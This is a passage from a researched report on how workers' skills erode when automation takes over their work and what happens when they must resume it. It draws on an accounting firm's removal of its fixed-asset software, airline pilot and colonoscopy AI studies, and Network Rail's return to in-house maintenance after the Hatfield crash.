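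By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. That was one and a half to two and a half years after the removal, depending on when in 2015 it happened. Neither paper gives a date for full recovery or says what the relearning cost. One accountant who had mostly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which suggests that relearning took considerable labor.

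### What AccComp could draw on

AccComp had several advantages that another firm might lack. Most importantly, it still employed the accountants whom the program had freed for other tasks, so it could retrain them when it needed them to do the work again. A few people also had experience to build on. Sue had worked at the firm long before the program arrived, and Carol and John, the team leader, had both done fixed-asset accounting. An insurer that has let most of its claims handlers go would first have to recruit people to retrain.

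The program's maker was still in business and willing to help AccComp. A firm that needed its people back because its supplier had collapsed would not have that help. The accounting rules were also published, and anyone could attend courses on them, whereas no public course teaches a new claims handler one insurer's private exceptions. Accounting errors can often be corrected months later if the client is patient, which gave AccComp time to learn.

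AccComp could also reconstruct the program's method because the program followed fixed rules. An AI agent that assesses each case separately may leave a record of its decisions but no formula that people can copy into a spreadsheet. However, unlike FAMSyst, a modern AI system could write a manual before the firm switched it off, or remain in use to advise the accountants and check their work. A system with information about Finnish tax rules might well have flagged the missing allocations in the first month.

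Even with these advantages, AccComp needed well over a year before its accountants were clearly getting better at one specialized task.

### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained what happened with a causal diagram in which some effects strengthen their own causes. They adapted it from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden," in which a quick fix makes the lasting solution harder to reach. In their example, someone drinks coffee to make up for lack of sleep. The coffee helps at once, so the person puts off sleeping properly and comes to need more coffee.

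At AccComp, the burden was fixed-asset accounting. The accountants could lighten it by doing the work attentively and gradually getting better at it until it felt easy, or they could hand it to the program and have relief immediately. A firm can do both, but the program helps sooner, so it is tempting to rely on it alone.

Relying on the program then changed how the accountants worked:

1. The program performed well, so they assumed that all was well.
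2. They paid less attention to the steps, the tax rules and the finished reports.
3. Their skills faded or never developed.
4. Doing the work by hand would now have been harder than before, which gave them more reason to rely on the program.

A second loop involved management. Because the program did the accounting, the accountants had time for other work, and the firm's results improved. The managers saw this improvement and no errors, so they had no business reason to insist on training. Training at AccComp therefore stayed optional for everyone except the key user. The accountants paid even less attention, their skills declined further, and the firm came to depend more on the program.

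The loop through management is probably the more dangerous of the two, because a conscientious accountant can't easily make up for it. Someone who spent an afternoon recalculating a report by hand would have found that the program was right, and would have finished less work that day than colleagues who trusted it. Managers who judge the department by its output see an improvement as long as the system is running. Outside pressure can interrupt the loop, for example when a profession requires its members to prove their competence, but it did not at AccComp.

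Penttinen and Ruissalo, two of the researchers, suggested remedies to Athow, including practice without automation, workshops on unusual cases and regular checks in which employees must justify an output. Some of these resemble what AccComp did during its recovery. The 2023 paper left it to future research to test how well such measures work.

The diagram contains no numbers, so it doesn't show how long the decline takes or how hard it is to reverse. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a similar process mathematically. People in the model work either alone or with AI, and tend to copy others who are doing better. Their skill grows when they work alone and fades when they use AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone depends on AI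 and has lost the skill, the value of AI-assisted work has to fall below 0.32, in one example, before the group goes back to working alone. The first person to return starts with almost no skill, does badly, and may give up before improving enough for anyone to follow.

If people relearn twice as fast, that threshold rises to 0.49, so the group goes back sooner. The speed at which skills fade does not affect the threshold. A firm that wants to keep the option of returning therefore has reason to consider how quickly it could retrain people, as well as how much they are forgetting.

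The figures follow from the model's assumptions, and Lambiotte did not fit them to data from any workplace. The model also assumes that people choose how they work, but AccComp's accountants relearned the work largely because their managers didn't let them go back to the program. They would have gone back if they could.

### Reliability and explanations

A highly reliable system can be risky to depend on. At AccComp, the system's reliability was a large part of why the accountants stopped checking its work. Penttinen told Athow that it was, in a way, "too perfect."

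An experiment with recruiters supports this part of the explanation. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that required strong mathematics. Some worked without AI, and others received AI recommendations of varying quality. Dell'Acqua assigned the quality at random and told the recruiters what kind of AI they had. The applications were based on data about real people whose mathematical ability had been measured, so Dell'Acqua could score the recruiters' judgements. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and spent less time on each résumé. They were also less accurate than recruiters with worse AI, mainly because of how the more experienced recruiters behaved.

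The experiment measured effort, not the loss of skill over years. AccComp's case also differs because its program was close to perfect. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a useless AI does no harm because people do all the work themselves, and a perfect AI does no harm because its advice is always right. Harm occurs between these extremes, when people trust an AI that still makes mistakes. AccComp's reports stayed accurate while nobody checked them, and the firm's inattention hurt it only when it removed the program.

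A firm that considers only its own need for a backup may be right to invest less in human skill as its AI becomes more reliable, and might even let the skill go if the AI almost never fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that has to decide how much to involve workers in a task that AI does better. Involving them lowers output today but preserves skill for the times when the AI is unavailable. The paper distinguishes the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Greater reliability makes human skill less valuable as a backup because the firm needs it less often, and it can also leave workers with fewer chances to learn.

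By this reasoning, when AccComp let its accountants rely on a good program, its mistake was to judge the risk by how often the program made errors and to overlook the chance that its own managers would remove it. A firm that uses an AI agent could make the same mistake if it tracks the agent's error rate but ignores the chance that the supplier will withdraw the agent or a regulator will forbid it.

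The program's explanations may have increased reliance too. They were meant to help the accountants understand its work, and an accountant who studied them would probably have learned something. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that they also reassured the accountants, who knew they could look up the reasoning if needed. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about reliability. The accountants rarely used the help function, and the support available from the program's maker also reassured them.

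Explanations can have a similar effect when people do read them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to rely on a language model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw only its answer got the question right 22 percent of the time. Adding an explanation lowered this to 17 percent, while adding sources instead raised it to 32 percent. A firm that returns to having people do the work with AI advice therefore shouldn't assume that the AI's explanations will keep its staff alert, and sources that staff can check may help more.

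### How much one firm can show

The 2023 paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at AccComp. Only four of them had experienced the loss of skill themselves. For the 2018 paper, the researchers could find just three people who had used both the old and the new system. The interviews began in November 2016, after the firm had switched off the program, and ran until 2020. Nobody had tested the accountants before or while they used the program, so the evidence that they lost skill comes mostly from their own and their colleagues' memories.

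Memory is a particular problem here because the accountants disliked losing the program and may have exaggerated how well things went with it. The researchers tried to guard against this by comparing the four people's stories and asking again about inconsistencies. The stories agreed with one another and with what others at the firm said. The mismatched balance sheets and the call for outside consultants are also harder to misremember than a gradual loss of skill.

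The case is good evidence that a firm can lose track of its own process without noticing, but we can't tell from it how much of the trouble came from skill decay. The key user's departure may have mattered as much, since one person who knew about the allocations could have prevented the worst errors. AccComp has no records like those of the Mississippi paramedics that could separate the effects of departures from those of forgetting, so the case is poor evidence about how quickly its employees forget.

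The researchers also presented their explanation to four people at two other accounting companies, all of whom had read a summary of the theory beforehand. All four found it convincing and considered skill erosion a real problem. Their agreement suggests the explanation makes sense to people in the profession, but it doesn't show that their own firms had lost any skill.

### The managers' view of automation

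According to Rinta-Kahila, AccComp's accounting manager still considered the program highly beneficial and thought the team's own complacency had simply caught it off guard. In the 2018 paper, the manager welcomed the "return to the roots" because people had to understand the work again, but also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go." AccComp later tried to automate some repetitive steps in its new system, so its return to manual work was only partial.

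The managers may well be right. AccComp had seven years of quicker and more accurate reporting, followed by perhaps two years of disruption, and no published figures show whether the gains outweighed the damage. The firm might have avoided much of that damage by finding out what the program did before removing it. But even in the good years, AccComp's accountants took legal responsibility for reports that some of them could not have checked, so a serious mistake by the program would probably have gone to the tax office.

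## Airline pilots and endoscopists: staff who stay but stop practising

At AccComp, one accountant's departure may have done as much damage as the others' loss of skill. Skill decay is easier to isolate in professions where automation took over part of the work but the workers stayed. Airline pilots still fly hundreds of hours a year, though computers do most of the steering and navigating. Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, more recently began working with AI that points out suspicious growths. Researchers have tested both groups with the automation switched off.

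### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists usually study skill decay by training people in a task, keeping them away from it for a while and then testing them again. Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in a 1998 meta-analysis. Tatel (2023) points out in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that earlier reviews relied mostly on gaps of days or weeks, while gaps at work often last months or years. Tatel therefore did a new meta-analysis with a much larger set of studies. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports.

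It measures loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for speed. At that rate, accuracy falls by almost one standard deviation after a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, an average performer would then drop to about the 17th percentile of newly trained people.

People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed they had gained after about 13 months. Someone who made 20 errors before training and 4 afterwards would be back up to 12 in just over half a year. A firm that calls its people back may therefore find that they work at nearly their old pace but make many more mistakes.

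These rates are roughly in line with the rate David and Brachet estimated for Mississippi paramedics who stayed, which would have halved their accumulated experience in about eight months. The match may be partly luck, since the paramedic rate describes experience and these rates describe performance.

There are two reasons not to apply the averages directly to an office. Tatel counted only skills that involve physical movement, which excludes work such as judging whether a pipe leaked slowly. The averages also measure how much people lost of what they had gained in training, and someone with 20 years of practice may forget more slowly. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis closer to ordinary workplaces, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss was 0.08 after gaps of less than a day and between 0.24 and 0.84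 after longer ones, but it did not rise steadily with the length of the gap. What people had to remember probably mattered as much as how long they had been away.

### What airline pilots forget

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

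In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same split in pilots who had never stopped flying. They gave 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots about five hours of tests at NASA's Ames Research Center, mostly in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, including 623 in the past year. All had learned early to fly by hand and to navigate by radio beacon. Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two practised without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. None practised navigating by beacon.

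The pilots still flew well by hand. During the arrival, when flying without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed off course once in 48 opportunities. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than the autopilot, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The one clear difference was that pilots did worse with the flight director when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets while following it by hand, but only 2 of 32 without it. Their speeds during the arrival had shown a weaker version of this pattern. Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot was off. If so, a partly automated task can be harder than a fully manual one, which matters for a firm that plans to keep AI for some steps and give others back to people.

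The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Seven were at least two nautical miles off in placing the point for abandoning the landing, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment. They made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next, which Casner called "flat-out intellectual work" in an interview with Inside Science.

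The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, and then made some instruments fail. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when their altimeter or heading indicator gave false readings, about a third did not visibly check the working instruments elsewhere in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling. Most then lowered the nose, but only five added power, and half the pilots set off four or more warnings before they resolved the problem.

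About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think that whether pilots keep their navigation skills may depend on whether they follow what the computer is doing or think about other things while it runs. That would fit AccComp, where the accountants stopped following their program's calculations. But the evidence is only a correlation among 16 volunteers, and pilots who daydream a lot may simply be worse navigators.

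Casner and colleagues had no test results from earlier in these pilots' careers, so they inferred skill decay from the pilots' accounts of their training. Still, the same pilots did well at one kind of task and badly at another, so they are unlikely to have been just poor pilots or bad at simulators.

Most office work is more like the skills the pilots lost than the ones they kept. A claims handler who returned to kitchen claims after several years away could probably still enter a payment. But remembering what to check next, or noticing that a plumber's estimate looks odd, is more like navigating without the computer.

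### Rules that keep pilots in practice

US rules limit how long a pilot can go without flying. Casner and colleagues give the limit as almost two years for flying by sight without passengers, and six months for flying by instruments, which takes more mental work. These limits address pilots who stop flying altogether, but they do little to maintain the manual skills of an airline pilot who flies 600 hours a year, nearly all of them on autopilot.

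The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has relied heavily on advice to address that problem. In a safety alert, it asks airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions permit, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time. It advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) is a longer set of recommended practices for hand-flying and monitoring automated systems. The FAA wants airlines to give pilots opportunities to practise because it is concerned that too little practice may leave them unready when they suddenly need to take control, as AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reported.

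Pilots still don't seem to fly by hand much. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for airlines in the Americas, cites data from three large airlines showing that pilots flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. This was probably mostly during take-off and landing.

Hand-flying may also be the wrong thing to emphasize, because it mainly exercises the skill that lasts longest. A pilot can steer a whole arrival by hand while the computer handles the navigation, and get no practice at keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues recommended some extra hand-flying without the flight director, but they saw a greater need to practise navigation and fault-finding, whether in flight, in regular training or on computer-based simulators. They also suggested that pilots monitor the automation more actively, though they doubted that people can stay focused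 on a system that seldom fails.

Practice doesn't always help. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults. An insurer could make the same mistake by having its claims handlers rehearse the same five claims every year.

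There is good reason to believe pilots need practice, but much less evidence that the current rules and advice give them the right kind. *Procedural skill retention and decay* lists occasional chances to perform a task among the factors that may affect how fast people lose the skill. That is encouraging, but an airline can't use it to work out how many hours of practice its pilots need.

### Endoscopists in Poland

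In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In computer-aided detection, AI marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove, so the work is human-executed with advice from AI. The question for a firm is whether people who work with AI advice keep the ability to work without it.

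*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so some examinations were still done without it. The study compared these with examinations from before the AI arrived, covering about three months on each side between September 2021 and March 2022. It left out each center's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to allow for doctors getting used to it.

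The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

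The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change. Doctors found cancer in 0.8 percent of patients before and 1.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly less serious, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare in this sample to confirm this.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors come to rely on the AI and become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for polyps.

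These doctors kept practising, however, and did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 percent) in the second period without AI. Specialists with decades of experience seem unlikely to lose much ability in three months while still doing almost half their work unaided. If the AI did cause the drop, a change in attention seems more likely than forgetting. A doctor who has the AI on Monday might search a little less carefully without it on Tuesday. Such a habit could appear and disappear quickly.

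### Whether the AI caused the drop

The most serious objections appear in the paper itself. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the study had no record of how long each inspection took. The two groups of patients may also have differed. The second included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. But the reason for referral was missing for 37 percent of patients, which limits how well any adjustment could make the groups comparable.

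The results on days with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Loss of skill could produce the same pattern, since a doctor who searches less carefully shows the AI less of the colon, so these figures fit either explanation.

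The drop was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the 19 doctors, and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections, measured against what each group would have found at its earlier rate. Rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why rates fell more at some centers than at others, but it explains the overall drop only if detection rates in autumn 2021 were unusually high across all four centers combined.

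In December 2025 the journal published letters about the study and a reply. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) thought that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They did not consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) worried that trainees who wait for the AI's markings may never learn to search properly. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

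They also defended the paper's suggestion that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. In many trials, doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it, but part of that difference could arise because using AI makes the same doctors worse on the days without it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing separate hospitals. It covered more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' facilities, 42 with the AI devices and 97 serving as controls. The AI raised detection whatever the doctors' skill level, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), so the benefit in trials is unlikely to come only from doctors who got worse without AI.

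### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing yet to a test of a return to working without AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

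| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they lost it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed at any stage. Three of the six did worse at the end than at the beginning, and three did better.

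For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a drop of up to about five percentage points, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed. The AI also had not helped them, so they had little reason to start depending on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last stage, and one did only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The choice of measure could also matter, because the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimeters. If the Polish doctors mainly missed tiny adenomas, the same loss would not have shown up in Norway.

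A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the timing explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. As in Poland, examinations with and without AI took place over the same period, but detection without AI did not decline over three years, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this reassuring but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

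*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, AI advice can improve a department's headline figure while drawing doctors' attention away from the most important cases.

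Interviews in Canada give another reason to doubt that veterans quickly become dependent. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 endoscopists who had used such systems. Early-career doctors relied on the AI more and often responded to every alert, but most late-career doctors found it distracting and stopped using it. The Polish doctors had far more in common with the late-career group, although they could not choose when to use the AI because it was turned on and off for them as part of the trial.

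The studies don't establish that AI advice damages an expert's unaided skill. The Polish result is a reason to keep checking, but a change in patients and a heavier workload could account for much of it, and the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. These findings are fairly reassuring for a firm whose experts still do the work with AI advice, but less so for one whose agent does everything, because none of these doctors ever stopped doing colonoscopies.

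### Noticing the loss and paying for practice

The Polish drop, if it was real, appeared within three months, whereas the pilots had spent most of their careers with automation before NASA tested them. This doesn't show that doctors forget faster, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and couldn't tell when the navigation skills had been lost. The 1971 experiment suggests that four months without any flying can be enough for pilots to lose skills.

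Pilots' weak navigation showed up only in a simulator with hidden faults, because the computer navigates on an ordinary flight. In Poland, the drop in endoscopists' performance showed up during normal work, on days without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to check for such drops routinely by recording performance with and without AI separately. An insurer could similarly send its handlers a random sample of ordinary claims each month and compare their decisions with the agent's. This would show how well the handlers still work and give them some practice.

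That practice costs money and can put passengers or patients at risk. Airlines can buy simulator time or let pilots practise on passenger flights, which costs less but exposes passengers to some risk. The ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that airlines formally assess the risks of hand-flying on normal flights before setting their policies. In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues suggest regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. If doctors practise during real examinations, some patients may get worse care. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred on days without AI than on days with it. Insurers should find practice easier to arrange, because a colleague can correct a claims handler's wrong decision before any money goes out, though insurers still have to pay for the handlers' time.

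It is also unclear how much practice would be enough. The Polish doctors did almost half their examinations without AI, far more than any firm is likely to reserve for practice, and their unaided results still fell. If the AI caused the decline, switching it off now and then may not protect people's attention. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

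Some skills may not be worth the expense of maintaining. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it, Chehade said in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. A firm might reasonably expect AI agents to make an old skill unnecessary in the same way and let it go, but it may later have to give up its agent, which surgeons never had to do with their new instruments.

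## Railway maintenance in Britain: outsourced, then brought back in-house

Unlike pilots and endoscopists, who stayed with their employers while automation took over part of their work, most of Britain's track workers changed employers in the 1990s but kept doing the same work. Railtrack, the company that took over the national rail network when the government privatized British Rail, left track maintenance to contractors. Its successor, Network Rail, brought the work back in-house in 2003 and 2004, along with about 16,000 workers. Bringing contracted-out work back inside an organization is usually called backsourcing.

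### What Railtrack no longer had

British Rail's maintenance crews became seven units, which six contracting companies bought. In September 1995, these companies signed 35 regional contracts to maintain Railtrack's track, signals and electrical equipment. Separate contracts covered track renewal, which means replacing worn-out track instead of repairing it.

The maintenance contracts paid a fixed sum that shrank over time, because Railtrack assumed that private companies could cut costs by 30 percent. The contracts specified results, such as minutes of train delay, and mostly let the contractors decide what work to do and check it themselves. The contractors also received British Rail's maintenance management systems and most of its engineering records, according to Hope's article in Railway Gazette, based on a 2004 interview with Network Rail's deputy chief executive, Iain Coucher.

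Railtrack also lost many of British Rail's engineers, who saw better careers outside the company. *Network Rail* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, adds that the contracts were "closed book," so Railtrack had no clear idea what work it was paying for. Railtrack also had no register of the condition of its track, bridges and signals.

Gerald Corbett, who ran Railtrack from 1997 to 2000, gave a similar account to Wolmar, in *Ex Railtrack boss Gerald Corbett explains what happened at Ladbroke Grove*. He said that about 20,000 of the 30,000 employees went to the contractors, which left Railtrack, an asset management company, without information about its assets or the people who had managed them. But he also said that British Rail had never had a central database of track condition. If so, much of what British Rail knew about its track was probably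 in local files and in the heads of the people who worked on it.

The contractors didn't preserve all of this knowledge either. They were losing money on the fixed payments and cut their combined workforce from about 18,000 to 12,000 by 1999. They later had to restore the numbers, but Coucher said a lot of experience had gone by then.

### The Hatfield derailment

On October 17, 2000, an express train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 115 miles per hour, killing four people and injuring more than 70. A rail had broken into pieces under the train because of rolling contact fatigue, in which cracks grow as wheels repeatedly press on the steel.

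The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) states that the rail had already been identified as in poor condition, and that it should have been replaced or trains slowed down. Corbett told Wolmar that the new rail was lying beside the track, but nobody had closed the line to fit it. The contractor, Balfour Beatty, had also cut the size of its track patrols, so the remaining inspectors walked along the side of the line, where Corbett said they couldn't see the far rail.

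The final official report on the Hatfield crash, from 2006, blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage inspection and maintenance, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes the report on two of the Railtrack managers involved in checking the contractor's work. One found discussions of track work too technical to follow. The other, whose job description required "excellent knowledge" of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

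Railtrack still had some experts. In 1999 its head of track, David Ventry, warned that poor maintenance was a key reason broken rails had risen from 755 to 937 in a year. He also reported widespread failure to follow maintenance standards, according to Morse's *The importance of Corporate Memory in accident investigation*. Railtrack didn't act effectively on the advice. A few experts at headquarters could see that the network was getting worse, but they couldn't inspect every mile of it, and some of the managers between them and the contractors didn't understand the work.

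The investigators recommended that Railtrack set up systems giving it basic information, such as the number of track defects, and keep that information when a contract changed hands. They also wanted a database showing the condition of every rail, with deadlines for repairs.

### 1,800 speed restrictions

After the derailment, Railtrack had to find out how many other rails might break. It ordered trains to slow to 20 miles per hour wherever a crack was longer than 30 millimeters. Nobody knew how many places that would cover. Corbett said the best estimate was 300, but within three weeks there were 1,800 restrictions.

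Lack of knowledge was only part of the reason for the speed restrictions. The contractors, who had the track data, also applied the rule cautiously, and engineers feared prosecution if another train crashed. According to the National Audit Office, the government, the rail regulator and the safety authorities later thought Railtrack might have been too cautious, imposing restrictions too widely and for too long. With better records, engineers would still have feared prosecution, but they would have had some grounds for declaring a stretch of track safe.

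A committee of MPs found it "hard to understand" why such extensive emergency repairs were necessary if the earlier maintenance had been adequate, according to Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000).

Delays came to 7.9 million minutes in the last three months of 2000, compared with 3.4 million in the same months of 2001. The share of trains running on time fell from 88 percent before the accident to an average of 77 percent over the following few years. Morse puts Railtrack's compensation and other costs from Hatfield at £733 million. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. Hatfield contributed to this, as did a rise in the expected cost of modernizing the West Coast main line from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion.

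### Taking the work back

A parliamentary committee urged Railtrack to employ its maintenance workers directly and called its management of contractors a "woeful" failure, according to the trade magazine Building. But by May 2002 Railtrack had dropped plans to take direct control. Its new chief executive, John Armitt, wanted to give the contractors longer contracts instead, The Independent reported.

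Network Rail, which has no shareholders, took over in October 2002 and kept Armitt as chief executive. It first took back decisions about maintenance. Under the New Maintenance Programme, its own engineers decided which repairs to make and when, and checked the finished work, while contractors still did the physical work. In June 2003 it also took on more than 400 workers around Reading to learn what maintenance cost and how to do it more efficiently.

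Four months later, the company announced that it would take over maintenance everywhere, ending the contracts of seven companies in 20 areas. It expected to gain 18,500 people, according to Network Rail (2003), but gained about 16,000 by July 2004, when the transfer was complete. The company also gained more than 5,000 road vehicles, 600 depots and 11 training centers, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*. The transfer took 13 months from the start at Reading and nine from the announcement.

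Bringing maintenance in-house went quickly, largely because the workers transferred too. British employment law generally moves employees to the new employer on their existing terms when a service changes hands. The contractors might have kept their best people, but Coucher told Hope that this had not happened. At one contractor, Jarvis, all but 14 of the 3,250 people who worked on its contracts joined Network Rail.

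When it brought maintenance in-house, Network Rail rewrote every job description and set up a central group of 792 people, mainly to make methods more consistent. It hired the contractors' heavy machines for a year because it didn't own enough. It was also short of engineers, because the privatized industry had trained few beginners and companies mostly hired from one another. So it recruited engineers from fields such as road building and put them through conversion courses.

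Restoring the information took much longer than transferring the workers. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Annual Assessment of Network Rail 2004-05* (2005) reported that the program to improve records of the network's condition fell behind schedule that year while the company reorganized. Six years later, the National Audit Office's *Regulating Network Rail's efficiency* (2011) still found gaps in the company's figures on the cost of individual jobs. Network Rail had improved the poor figures it inherited from Railtrack, but the regulator could not yet fully rely on them.

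### Reliability and cost afterwards

Reliability improved. In 2004–05, the year it completed the transfer, Network Rail was responsible for 11.4 million minutes of delay, down from 13.7 million the year before. The Office of Rail Regulation found that delays from infrastructure failures fell by 23 percent and that the average failure delayed trains for 15 percent less time. By 2008–09, delays attributed to the company had fallen to 8.84 million minutes, according to Network Rail's *Regulator's Targets Beaten* (2009).

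Broken rails fell from more than 900 a year around the time of the Hatfield accident to 322 in 2004–05 (Network Rail, 2005) and 192 in 2006–07. In 2006–07, 88.1 percent of trains ran on time, the highest share in eight years according to Network Rail's *2007 annual return* (2007). Punctuality therefore took more than six years to return to its level before the accident.

The financial results are less impressive. Maintenance cost £1.32 billion in 2003–04, about 50 percent more in real terms than in 1995–96, even though contractors were supposed to make it cheaper. According to Public Finance's *Were value for money, says rail chief*, Armitt told MPs that bringing the work in-house had initially saved £70 million a year. That is only about 5 percent of the 2003–04 cost. Network Rail expected much larger savings later from standard methods and less use of agency labor.

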